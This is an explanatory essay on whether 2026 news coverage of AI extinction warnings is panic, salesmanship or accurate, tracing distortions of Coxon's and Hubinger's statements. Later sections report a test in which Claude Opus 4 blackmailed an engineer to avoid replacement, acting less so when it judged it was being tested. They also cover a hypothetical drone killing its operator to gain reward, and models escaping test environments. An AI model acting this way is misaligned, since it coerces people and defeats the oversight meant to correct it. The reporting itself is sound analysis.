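# Alarming headlines about AI risk: panic, manipulation or accurate warning

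## What the warnings say and what critics charge

Since 2023, newspapers, magazines and broadcasters have carried warnings that artificial intelligence could kill everyone on Earth. Many of those giving these warnings build AI for a living; others are academics, campaigners or politicians. The coverage has increased greatly since September 2026, and critics call it a panic, a sales pitch or a distraction.

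In this debate, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would qualify even if nobody died. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A person's p(doom) is their own estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People often quote a p(doom) without saying what time span it covers or which catastrophes they would count, which makes estimates hard to compare.

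### How AI could cause extinction

Those who warn of extinction describe more than one route to it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, describes a slow one. In *Survival of the Fittest*, an essay in Time, Hendrycks (2023) imagines a chief executive who lets an AI assistant draft emails. As the assistant improves, the executive hands it the whole inbox, and then larger decisions. Companies that hold back lose to companies that don't, and eventually AI systems run the economy and people notice too late that they have lost control. What happens to people then depends on what the AI systems aim at, so alignment is central to the argument. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* recounts a stranger scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. In it, an AI with an aim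 as harmless as making diamonds could kill everyone, without malice, because human bodies contain atoms it can use. People could also use AI to cause harm deliberately, and Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*, cites an email in which Hendrycks listed AI-made bioweapons among the dangers.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, thinks such stories leave out a step. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) argues that even if a machine is superintelligent and wants to take over, somebody still has to explain how it gets from there to killing every last person. The objection is strongest against claims of extinction. It is weaker against claims of existential risk more broadly, since a permanent loss of control would count even if most people were still alive.

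### From the pause letter to September 2026

The headlines of 2023 began with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. Its signers called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a week earlier. Fortune (2023) reported that the institute's founders included the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter. It raises the prospect of propaganda, lost jobs, "nonhuman minds" that might replace people, and loss of control over civilisation, but never uses the word "extinction".

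A one-sentence statement released on 30 May 2023 called for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be made a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. CJR's *Q&A* (2023) with the journalist John Mecklin explains that the statement was short because the signers did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many experts took the risk seriously, but they don't show that the experts agreed on its size. The center's own headline blurred this by putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", when the signers had asked only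 that both be global priorities.

The cover of TIME's 12 June 2023 issue read "The End of Humanity", with the letters A and I lit up in the last word, and carried the subtitle "How Real is the Risk?" TheWrap's *Time Cover on AI Declaring ‘End of Humanity’ Slammed as Fake News* collected hostile replies from Twitter, including one user's complaint that the cover was "not only widely inaccurate but dangerous". A few angry tweets are a poor measure of what readers thought, but they contain most of the complaints critics have made since.

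In 2025 the warnings grew longer and more detailed. That April, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario that follows a fictional lab through successive models. As a reader summarized it in a comment on the LessWrong post *On the Adolescence of Technology*, Agent-2 is mostly aligned, Agent-3 is misaligned but doesn't work against its makers, and Agent-4 does. One of the scenario's two endings is human extinction. In September, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for the claim in its title. Marcus's review found it useful as a call to take AI risk seriously but weak on how the killing would actually happen. Demands also grew that autumn, when the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly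 agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement.

The latest wave began in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). Within days, several technology chief executives were calling for a slowdown.

### Who says what

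James A. Lewis takes the plainest sceptical position. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Lewis calls the existential threat "nonsense with no basis in fact" and compares it to the famine that one magazine announced in 1964 and the overpopulation that others feared in the 1970s. This is the charge of panic, meaning public alarm out of proportion to its cause. Lewis attributes the warnings to the cultural memory of the atomic bomb, a loss of faith in government and an internet that rewards horror stories. Lewis lists only alarms that came to nothing, but the same article grants that nuclear weapons did pose an existential risk, so some alarms about technology have been right.

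Richard Seymour charges AI insiders with manipulation for money. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), he argues that when they say their product could end humanity, they mean that their work is supremely important and demands unprecedented investment. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, likewise thinks apocalyptic ideas feed the sector's "abysmal hunger for investment capital". The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls the companies' warnings "doom trolling" and asks the labs to act like normal consumer companies, which explain a product's benefits, justify its cost and affirm that they don't intend to cause existential damage with it. Some scholars use the term "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a company's inflated claims while attacking the company.

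Other critics see the warnings as a bid for power but disagree about who is making it. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, suspects executives of frightening lawmakers into adopting rules that the executives write and that burden smaller and foreign rivals, which is known as regulatory capture. The Freethink article instead blames two overlapping movements: the rationalists, who gathered around online forums such as LessWrong, and effective altruism, which seeks the most good per dollar or hour and is a large funder of work on AI risk. It names three rich donors (Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried) and criticizes reporters for rarely mentioning them. The White House has also questioned the motives behind the September warnings, according to Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026). Evidence against the companies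 would not prove the case against the movements, or the reverse, because a company that wants investment and a campaign that wants the company stopped have opposite aims.

The charge that warnings about AI are a distraction predates the current wave. Sociologist Alex Hanna and linguist Emily Bender made it in 2024 in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list present harms including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that enables wage theft. They urge regulators to work on these and ignore what they regard as junk science about all-powerful machines. Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that the companies point elsewhere so that nobody looks at environmental destruction and the exploitation of labour, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with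 fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, finds the timing suspicious because the chief executives spoke up just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement, would reply that it never asked anyone to choose between present and future harms, since its press release said it was crucial to address the harms people already feel.

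Others think the warnings are accurate and that the public needs them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's posts by saying he was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) quotes Hubinger's post and sensibly cautions that the figure is one man's estimate about something without precedent, not a measurement, and that some serious researchers put it at effectively zero. The argument for telling the public rests on what people might do in response. Hendrycks compared the moment to the years before the atomic bomb, when scientists still had time to talk about what they were making. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to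 Coxon by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, Huamani reported.

Another group accepts the danger but objects to how others present it. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 20,000-word essay on AI's risks. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei asked readers to avoid "doomerism", which for him includes thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accusing Amodei of "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly". Coxon made a similar complaint in a post that Marcus reproduces, writing that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press while expressing fear elsewhere. If he is right, the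 headlines that quote these executives understate what they believe.

People with quite different views of the risk criticize journalists. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accepts that rushed adoption of AI could kill people on a large scale, but accuses the press of falsely telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody. Torres (2026), in *The Media Is Failing Us*, writes as a former insider of the movements behind much existential-risk research and objects that reporters interview their members without knowing where the movements' ideas come from. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complains simply that the coverage leaves readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

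### Truth, motive and effect

Much of this dispute is between people who are answering different questions. Some address whether AI could kill everyone, which depends on the machines and the world they act in. Others address why someone makes that claim, or how voters, investors and legislators respond when millions of people hear it.

Marcus considers extinction by 2030 a fantasy, but accepts that at least some people in the labs really do fear it. Marcus also says their talk has made the labs richer, because investors "toss in billions more" whenever someone screams that AI will kill us all. Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, allows in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be both self-interested and true. The risks can be real, and so can the rewards of the trillion-dollar stock market listings that OpenAI and Anthropic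 both have in view. Serazio also says the fear helps to sell AI "intentional or not", which makes the charge about effect rather than motive. Lennard likewise argues that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms regardless of what the chief executives believe.

When Coxon insists that his warning is no "marketing stunt", he is defending his motives, but he could be sincere and still be wrong. A critic who shows that a lab profits from fear has not shown that the fear is baseless. Motive still matters because most readers cannot check a claim about superintelligence themselves and have to judge it by who is making it. They can reasonably put less trust in a speaker who stands to gain and more in one who gives something up. But motive affects only how far to take someone's word, because an argument or experiment can be inspected no matter who paid for it.

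Claims about the effects of warnings need their own evidence, which may contradict the obvious account. Four days after Marcus wrote that warnings bring in money, Lennard noted that AI stocks had fallen during the same burst of coverage. Share prices move for many reasons over a few days, so the fall doesn't refute Marcus, but it is the right kind of evidence to look for. The table lists other examples.

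| Charge or claim | Question | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The headlines are panic | Truth | Alarm rises while evidence of danger stays flat | Alarm follows documented failures to control AI systems |
| The warnings sell AI | Motive, effect | Lab staff are calmer in private than in public; investment rises after warnings | Private fear matches public fear; warnings cost the labs money |
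| The warnings win the labs favourable rules | Motive, effect | Labs back rules that mainly burden their rivals | Labs back rules that bind themselves hardest |
| A funded movement drives the headlines | Motive | Most warnings trace back to the same few donors | Researchers without ties to those donors give the same warnings |
| Extinction talk distracts from present harms | Effect | Attention to present harms falls as extinction talk rises | Attention to both rises together |
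| The warnings are accurate and needed | Truth, effect | Alignment methods fail as models grow stronger; warnings lead to measures that reduce the risk | Alignment methods keep working; warnings lead to no useful measures |

Waiting to see what happens is a weak test of the claim in the last row. The low end of Hubinger's figure is a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, which puts the probability of survival at 0.9, compared with 1 if there is no risk. Someone who starts by giving these two views equal credence and is still alive in 2036 should then give the first a credence of 0.9/(0.9 + 1), or about 47%, a drop of less than three percentage points. If extinction did occur, no one would be left to learn the result. Anyone who wants to know sooner has to look at how AI systems behave now and how well people can control them.

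## How a warning becomes a headline

Several people usually handle a warning about AI before the public sees it. A researcher writes a paper or a post, and a press office may summarize it. A reporter then turns it into a story, an editor writes a headline, and readers share the headline with their own comments. Each version tends to be shorter than the one before, so conditions ("if nobody solves alignment"), time spans, expressions of doubt and the speaker's name may be dropped.

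Researchers have measured this chain most carefully in health news. Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from British universities with the papers behind them and with 668 news stories that followed. Forty percent of the press releases exaggerated the paper's advice to readers. When a press release exaggerated the advice, 58% of the news stories did too, compared with 17% when it did not. The study was observational, so other causes are possible, but it suggests that reporters often repeat exaggerations from press releases. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 press release headline about nuclear war shows that the same thing can happen with AI.

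A warning loses more detail when people share an article after seeing only its headline and preview text. S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts and estimated that about three quarters of shares came from people who had not opened the link.

### The Coxon thread and the first replies

Jacob Coxon published his warning without a press office, in a thread of seven posts on the evening of 8 September, Pacific time, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). He began by announcing his resignation and accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of irresponsibility. In the third post he wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", and gave the end of the decade as the timeframe. He said staff at Anthropic understand the stakes but feel locked in a race, because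 they expect everyone else to act less responsibly. He thought preventing a catastrophe might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

The most famous sentence in the thread, about the end of the decade, is a claim about what other people believe. Coxon gave no probability. The Next Web noted that his argument was more specific than the summaries suggested. He said the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, but he did not call it fake. He also said private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

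Coxon had arranged some coverage in advance. According to paddo, sceptics found that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and that three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. Critics have also claimed that a PR firm booked his interviews. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, saw "opportunistic media coordination" but no mass political campaign. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, suspected that Coxon had asked advocacy groups to help share the thread, but called this normal and thought nobody had expected it to spread so widely. An embargoed interview is a common way to release news and explains why a detailed story was ready so early.

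Evan Hubinger replied the same evening. The journalist Yashar Ali relayed the reply at 9:24 p.m. Pacific time, in a note that placed it directly beneath Coxon's warning (Ali, 2026). *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces the post, in which Hubinger gives the estimate of more than 10% within the next decade as his personal view. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In a follow-up that appears in Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, Hubinger said the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

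Two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon. Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", a wider category than Hubinger's, and added that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Newport quotes his post at length in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) reports that Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Other writers soon attributed these remarks differently. The blogger paddo cites Lichtenberg's article but credits "broadly accurate" to both men, and TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) seems to credit Coxon with Marks's remark about senior staff.

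Some coverage also exaggerated Coxon's career. He wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic doing research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Nearly all of that time was at OpenAI. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months, while TechSpot reported that he arrived only in July. The Chinese business outlet Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026) said he had *led* pretraining research at both companies. Coxon also told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. A guest on PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) said that he "no longer has skin in the game", which overlooks the OpenAI shares.

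PBS News Hour reported more than 70 million views of the thread on 9 September. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, put the total at over 150 million by the next day, and paddo counted 169 million on the 13th. Some writers treated views as people. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, wrote that the post had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but one person can account for several views.

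Earlier resignations over the same issue had attracted far less attention. Lichtenberg reports that Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million. He suggests that public anger about data centres had prepared the audience. He also points to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible just because people keep encountering it. As Lichtenberg says, a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so 169 million views do not make Coxon more credible than Leike. Lambert's explanation is that "fear sells", while Paddo thinks confirmation from colleagues made the difference. These explanations are compatible, and a single viral thread is not enough evidence to tell how much each contributed.

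The companies' leaders responded more slowly than their researchers, though some coverage suggested otherwise. The Washington Times (2026) reported the thread alongside warnings from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. None of these was a reply to Coxon. Pachocki had published his blog post before the thread appeared, and Amodei's figure of 25% dated from September 2025. That figure was his estimate of the chance that things go "really, really badly", not of extinction, and according to the Washington Times it included severe job disruption and misuse.

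Anthropic told CBS that its safeguards were among the strongest in the industry, a reply that paddo calls boilerplate. OpenAI gave three outlets no comment. On 13 September, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In an essay published the day before, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he shared Coxon's concern about recursive self-improvement but said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on such work. The headline version, in which the chief executive agrees with the man who quit, correctly reports that they agree about the danger but misleadingly suggests that they also agree about the remedy.

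Other responses were hostile. Elon Musk, who runs a rival lab, called the thread a psy-op, Huxiu reported. A Pentagon official dismissed the warnings as a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. A claim that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had called the thread "outlandish" also circulated, but Paddo could find no primary source for it and left it out of his argument.

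### Hubinger's estimate in the headlines

Within a day, Hubinger's figure had reached local news sites, national television and explainers such as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The table compares some of the published versions with his own words.

| Where it appeared | Wording | Whose estimate | By when | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" | Hubinger's own | September 2036 | More than 10% |
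| Fox LA, headline | "over 10% chance to 'kill all humans' within next decade" | An Anthropic researcher's | Next decade | More than 10% |
| Maxwell, headline | "10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans' Within 10 Years" | An Anthropic researcher's | Ten years | 10% |
| PBS News Hour, guest | "We think there's a more than 10 percent chance" | Several Anthropic scientists' | Within a decade | More than 10% |
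| paddo, summary | "over 10% this decade" | The alignment lead's | This decade | More than 10% |
| Axios, opening line | "a non-zero chance of AI killing off humanity in the next decade" | AI researchers' | Next decade | Above zero |
| Chen, headline | "10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon" | Coxon's | 2030 | 10% |

Chen's headline is the least accurate. It attributes Hubinger's number to Coxon, makes the deadline about six years earlier and omits "more than". The article beneath it credits Hubinger and gives the right time span, so anyone who read two paragraphs would have found the mistake. The confusion probably arose because Coxon wrote "the end of the decade" and Hubinger "the next decade", and people shared the two posts together from the first evening. An accurate headline would have fit in the same space. "AI Extinction Risk Above 10% Within Decade, Says Anthropic's Hubinger"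 has ten words, the same number as Chen's.

If the risk is exactly 10% over ten years and spread evenly across them, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030, about 4.3 years after the post, is 1 − 0.9^0.43, or roughly 4.4%. By changing the date, Chen's headline more than doubles that figure. Hubinger may not think the risk is spread evenly, since he is worried about systems that nobody has built yet, but he never gave a figure for 2030.

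Other outlets changed the date of Coxon's warning, which was about the next few years. Williamson (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, quotes him correctly in the article, but the quotation in the headline is not in his words and extends the period by several years. Huxiu's Chinese translation of an English essay puts the danger at the end of the century.

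The Axios opening shows that journalists can weaken a warning as well as strengthen it. A one-in-a-billion chance is also "non-zero", so the phrase tells readers almost nothing about the estimate of a man who said more than one in ten. The Associated Press softened Coxon's warning differently. Its story, which ran in Fortune (2026) and on the PBS website, said that "some" people working on AI believe it could threaten human life. Coxon had written "the people building AI" and "kill us all". The agency's version is less accurate as a report of what he wrote, but easier to defend as a statement about the industry. Lambert, for one, thinks a substantial group at the labs holds views like Coxon's but isn't sure that it is a majority.

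Coverage can also add conditions that the source never stated. In the opening paragraph, Maxwell reports that Hubinger gave a 10% chance "without proper safeguards", but Hubinger's post contains no such condition. Hubinger gave an overall estimate, which already allows for whatever safeguards he expects people to build. A reader of Maxwell's version could conclude that proper safeguards would remove the risk, while Hubinger was saying that nobody at Anthropic yet has a plan that would.

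News coverage confused who had said what. The Week's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) put Hubinger's words in front of Coxon's name, and its summary described the AI race as "accelerating towards human extinction", without the "could". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) merged three researchers into one warning about "this decade", a time span that came from Coxon, not Hubinger. Forlini's headline attributed to Coxon the claim that AI could kill everyone by 2030, which he had reported as other people's belief. On PBS News Hour, the host, Geoff Bennett, wrongly attributed "roughly 10 percent" to Coxon. But the seven-minute interview also had room for context that the headlines had left out. Bennett explained that nobody was describing a chatbot out to kill people, and his guest, the Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar, stressed how uncertain the forecasts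 were.

Some direct quotations of Hubinger were inaccurate. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, quotes him as writing that "the percentage will exceed 10% within the next decade". This looks like the result of a translation, and it makes his present estimate sound like a prediction that the odds will rise. Chen quotes him as saying that Anthropic has "no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", but he wrote that it does "not yet have" one.

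Newport quoted both Hubinger and Marks accurately, but his headline said Anthropic had "threatened" to kill billions of people. A threat requires an intention to cause harm unless someone complies, whereas Hubinger had described a danger that he is trying to reduce. Readers can weigh Newport's argument that a company deserves anger for building something it considers this dangerous, but the headline makes a different claim. Software now also summarizes such warnings. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents, and its entry *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) includes a summary labeled as AI-generated. The summary contains the phrase "could threaten humanity" but no percentage or date. The monitor listed the resignation among AI incidents and hazards, although a resignation is news about people's opinions.

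Even an exact quotation can mean different things to different people. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab, but outside it sounds like a safety engineer announcing that one flight in ten will crash. The comparison is imperfect because crash rates come from counting flights, and there is no similar count for extinctions. But Hubinger did write a number and a deadline, so readers who took him to mean that extinction was a serious possibility within ten years understood him correctly.

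Some of the science fiction came from Coxon himself, not from reporters. In a video listing on CBS News' *Anthropic files for IPO as it competes for AI dominance*, he says that AI development "doesn't look that different" from "Terminator". He was more careful on CNN. Zeteo reported that he told Anderson Cooper he feared AI being used to make itself more intelligent, not what models can do now.

### The rogue drone and the blackmail test

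In September 2026 the original posts were public, so anyone could compare them with the headlines. That is harder when the source is a speech or a long technical document.

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing for the US Air Force, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's report, Hamilton described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying missile sites, while a human operator could veto each strike. The drone killed the operator, he said, because the vetoes kept it from earning points. When its trainers penalized it for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to reach it. The society's report put this under a subheading about Skynet, the computer system that tries to exterminate humanity in the Terminator films. Vice ran the story under the headline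 "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test".

No such test had taken place. An Air Force spokesperson told Insider that the service had run no such simulation, and Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. Vice changed its headline. The error was in the speech itself, so an outlet could quote Hamilton accurately and still mislead its readers unless it checked with the Air Force.

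Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator vetoes three of the strikes. A drone that obeys scores 70, while one that first kills the operator can hit all ten sites and score 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator reduces that score to 50, so obeying scores higher, but destroying the tower carries no penalty and still yields 100. This shows what a badly designed reward would favour, but not whether a drone would learn such a strategy in a real training run, which would also require a simulator in which it could attack the operator and the tower. Hamilton's story, unlike an actual simulation, was not evidence about whether that would happen.

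The blackmail headlines of May 2025 were based on an experiment that Anthropic described in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report published with the model. Testers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. They also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and sharing the model's values. It did so more often when the emails implied that the replacement had different values.

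Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. The system card reported that when the model had other options, it strongly preferred to plead its case, for example by emailing decision-makers. TechCrunch's headline was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline", and the BBC's was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". Both articles explained that the company was fictional, but the headlines used the present tense and left out the word "test", which made the blackmail sound habitual. TechCrunch's headline also described engineers trying to take the model offline, which no engineer in the experiment was doing. A person who read only the headline could reasonably have taken 84% as the chance that Claude would blackmail its own user, when it was the rate in one scenario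 that testers had built to provoke blackmail.

The blackmail story should be treated differently from the drone story. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), which Hubinger co-authored, tested sixteen models from several companies in similar scenarios and found blackmail in models from all the main developers. It also examined whether Claude Opus 4 had been playing along with an obvious test. The model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. A model's statements are imperfect evidence of how it is treating a situation, but the gap counts against the idea that it threatened people only because it had recognised a test. The researchers had seen no such behaviour in real use. The experiment was evidence that a model can choose harm under narrow conditions, and those conditions were most of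 what the headlines left out.

### What studies of AI coverage have counted

Examples like these can show how a distortion happens but not how often. To measure the frequency, researchers have to choose a sample of stories before they know what is in them, and then classify every one.

*An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen at the Reuters Institute in Oxford, examined 760 articles on AI from six British news outlets over eight months. More than half focused on new industry products and 12% mentioned Elon Musk, according to New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2023). On this evidence, the typical AI story was closer to a product announcement than to an alarm, though the sample dates from well before ChatGPT.

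In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied about thirty years of New York Times articles. They paid crowdworkers to label the passages on AI for optimism or pessimism and for particular hopes and fears. The coverage was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout, though worry about losing control of AI grew in the later years.

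*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, a peer-reviewed study by Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund, found a sharper change around ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The researchers collected 5,846 articles from widely read English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after the launch. They analysed more than 49,000 sentences using frame semantics, which uses the words in a sentence to identify the kind of situation it describes, such as someone running a risk. In the six months after the launch, coverage rose tenfold, centred more on experts and political leaders, and linked AI more closely with danger.

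None of these measures gives the share of stories about extinction. "Danger" includes fraud and lost jobs, and "loss of control" includes many outcomes that would kill no one. The 2018 and 2022–23 samples also differ in country and method, so comparing them doesn't give a reliable trend. All three studies stop years before Coxon's thread. They do support the modest conclusion that coverage of AI began upbeat and commercial and moved towards danger after ChatGPT. A better count would take a random sample of stories from September 2026 and have coders classify the headline and the body separately. That would also show how often a headline contradicts its own article, as Chen's did.

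### Whether reporters asked for evidence

The Reuters Institute complained that journalists "rarely question" whether products containing AI are the best solution to a problem. In September 2026 critics made the same complaint, this time about fear rather than hype. Forlini called Coxon's post vague and without proof, writing that he named no project that anyone could shut down and shared no emails or examples of leaders ignoring a warning. She quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said he was not blowing the whistle on either company because he had revealed nothing that wasn't already public. In the headline of its interview, Axios nonetheless called him a "whistleblower", a word that leads readers to expect documents.

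The complaint fits some of Coxon's claims better than others. He said that people at the labs believe AI could kill everyone, and the right evidence for that is what those people say. Hubinger, Marks and Benton supplied some within hours, under their own names. His claim that executives express more fear in private than in public is harder to check, and Open's *'AI could kill us all'* told its readers that nobody could verify it independently. The accusation that neither company is "acting responsibly" needs specific incidents as evidence. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was concerned about what the pressure to race would lead it to do. That is much milder than the first post of his thread, and many people who saw the thread will never have seen the interview.

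Other reporters tested the warning against things they could check. Gizmodo's *'The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All'* responded to Coxon's claim that no other human activity is as dangerous by pointing to a current war involving the country with the largest nuclear arsenal, and to greenhouse gas emissions. For Scientific American's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall (2026) asked security specialists about the summer's break-ins. OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had broken into real systems during tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet.

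Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, and that better security practice might be the more attainable place to start. He declined to predict the future and said that alignment looked much harder than his own work. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, expected a large enough group of cooperating AI agents to find a way in eventually, because existing defences assume human attackers, who have to sleep. Both companies sell security, which may incline them to see a security problem. But Dinaburg and Aggarwal could judge the break-ins, and they distinguished what had already happened from what Coxon and Hubinger feared would follow. Coxon, Hubinger, Anthropic and OpenAI did not reply to Hall's requests for comment.

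## Whether the extinction warnings are accurate

Hubinger did not explain how he reached his estimate of more than 10%, and few interviewers asked him. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, wrote that the number seemed "plucked out of thin air, which is not how probabilities work". An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting how many houses burned last year, and nobody can do that for extinction. But people also estimate the probability of a particular election result or war, which can't be counted this way either, and some do it much better than others. Hubinger's figure is a judgment of this kind, so its value depends on the reasoning and evidence behind it.

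Other prominent researchers have given similar figures. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", as Ball reported in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the field, lists estimates from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, who long led AI research at Meta, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. A reporter can therefore get almost any headline by choosing whom to call. Surveys reduce this problem because the people running them decide whom to ask before they know the answers.

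### What AI researchers say when asked

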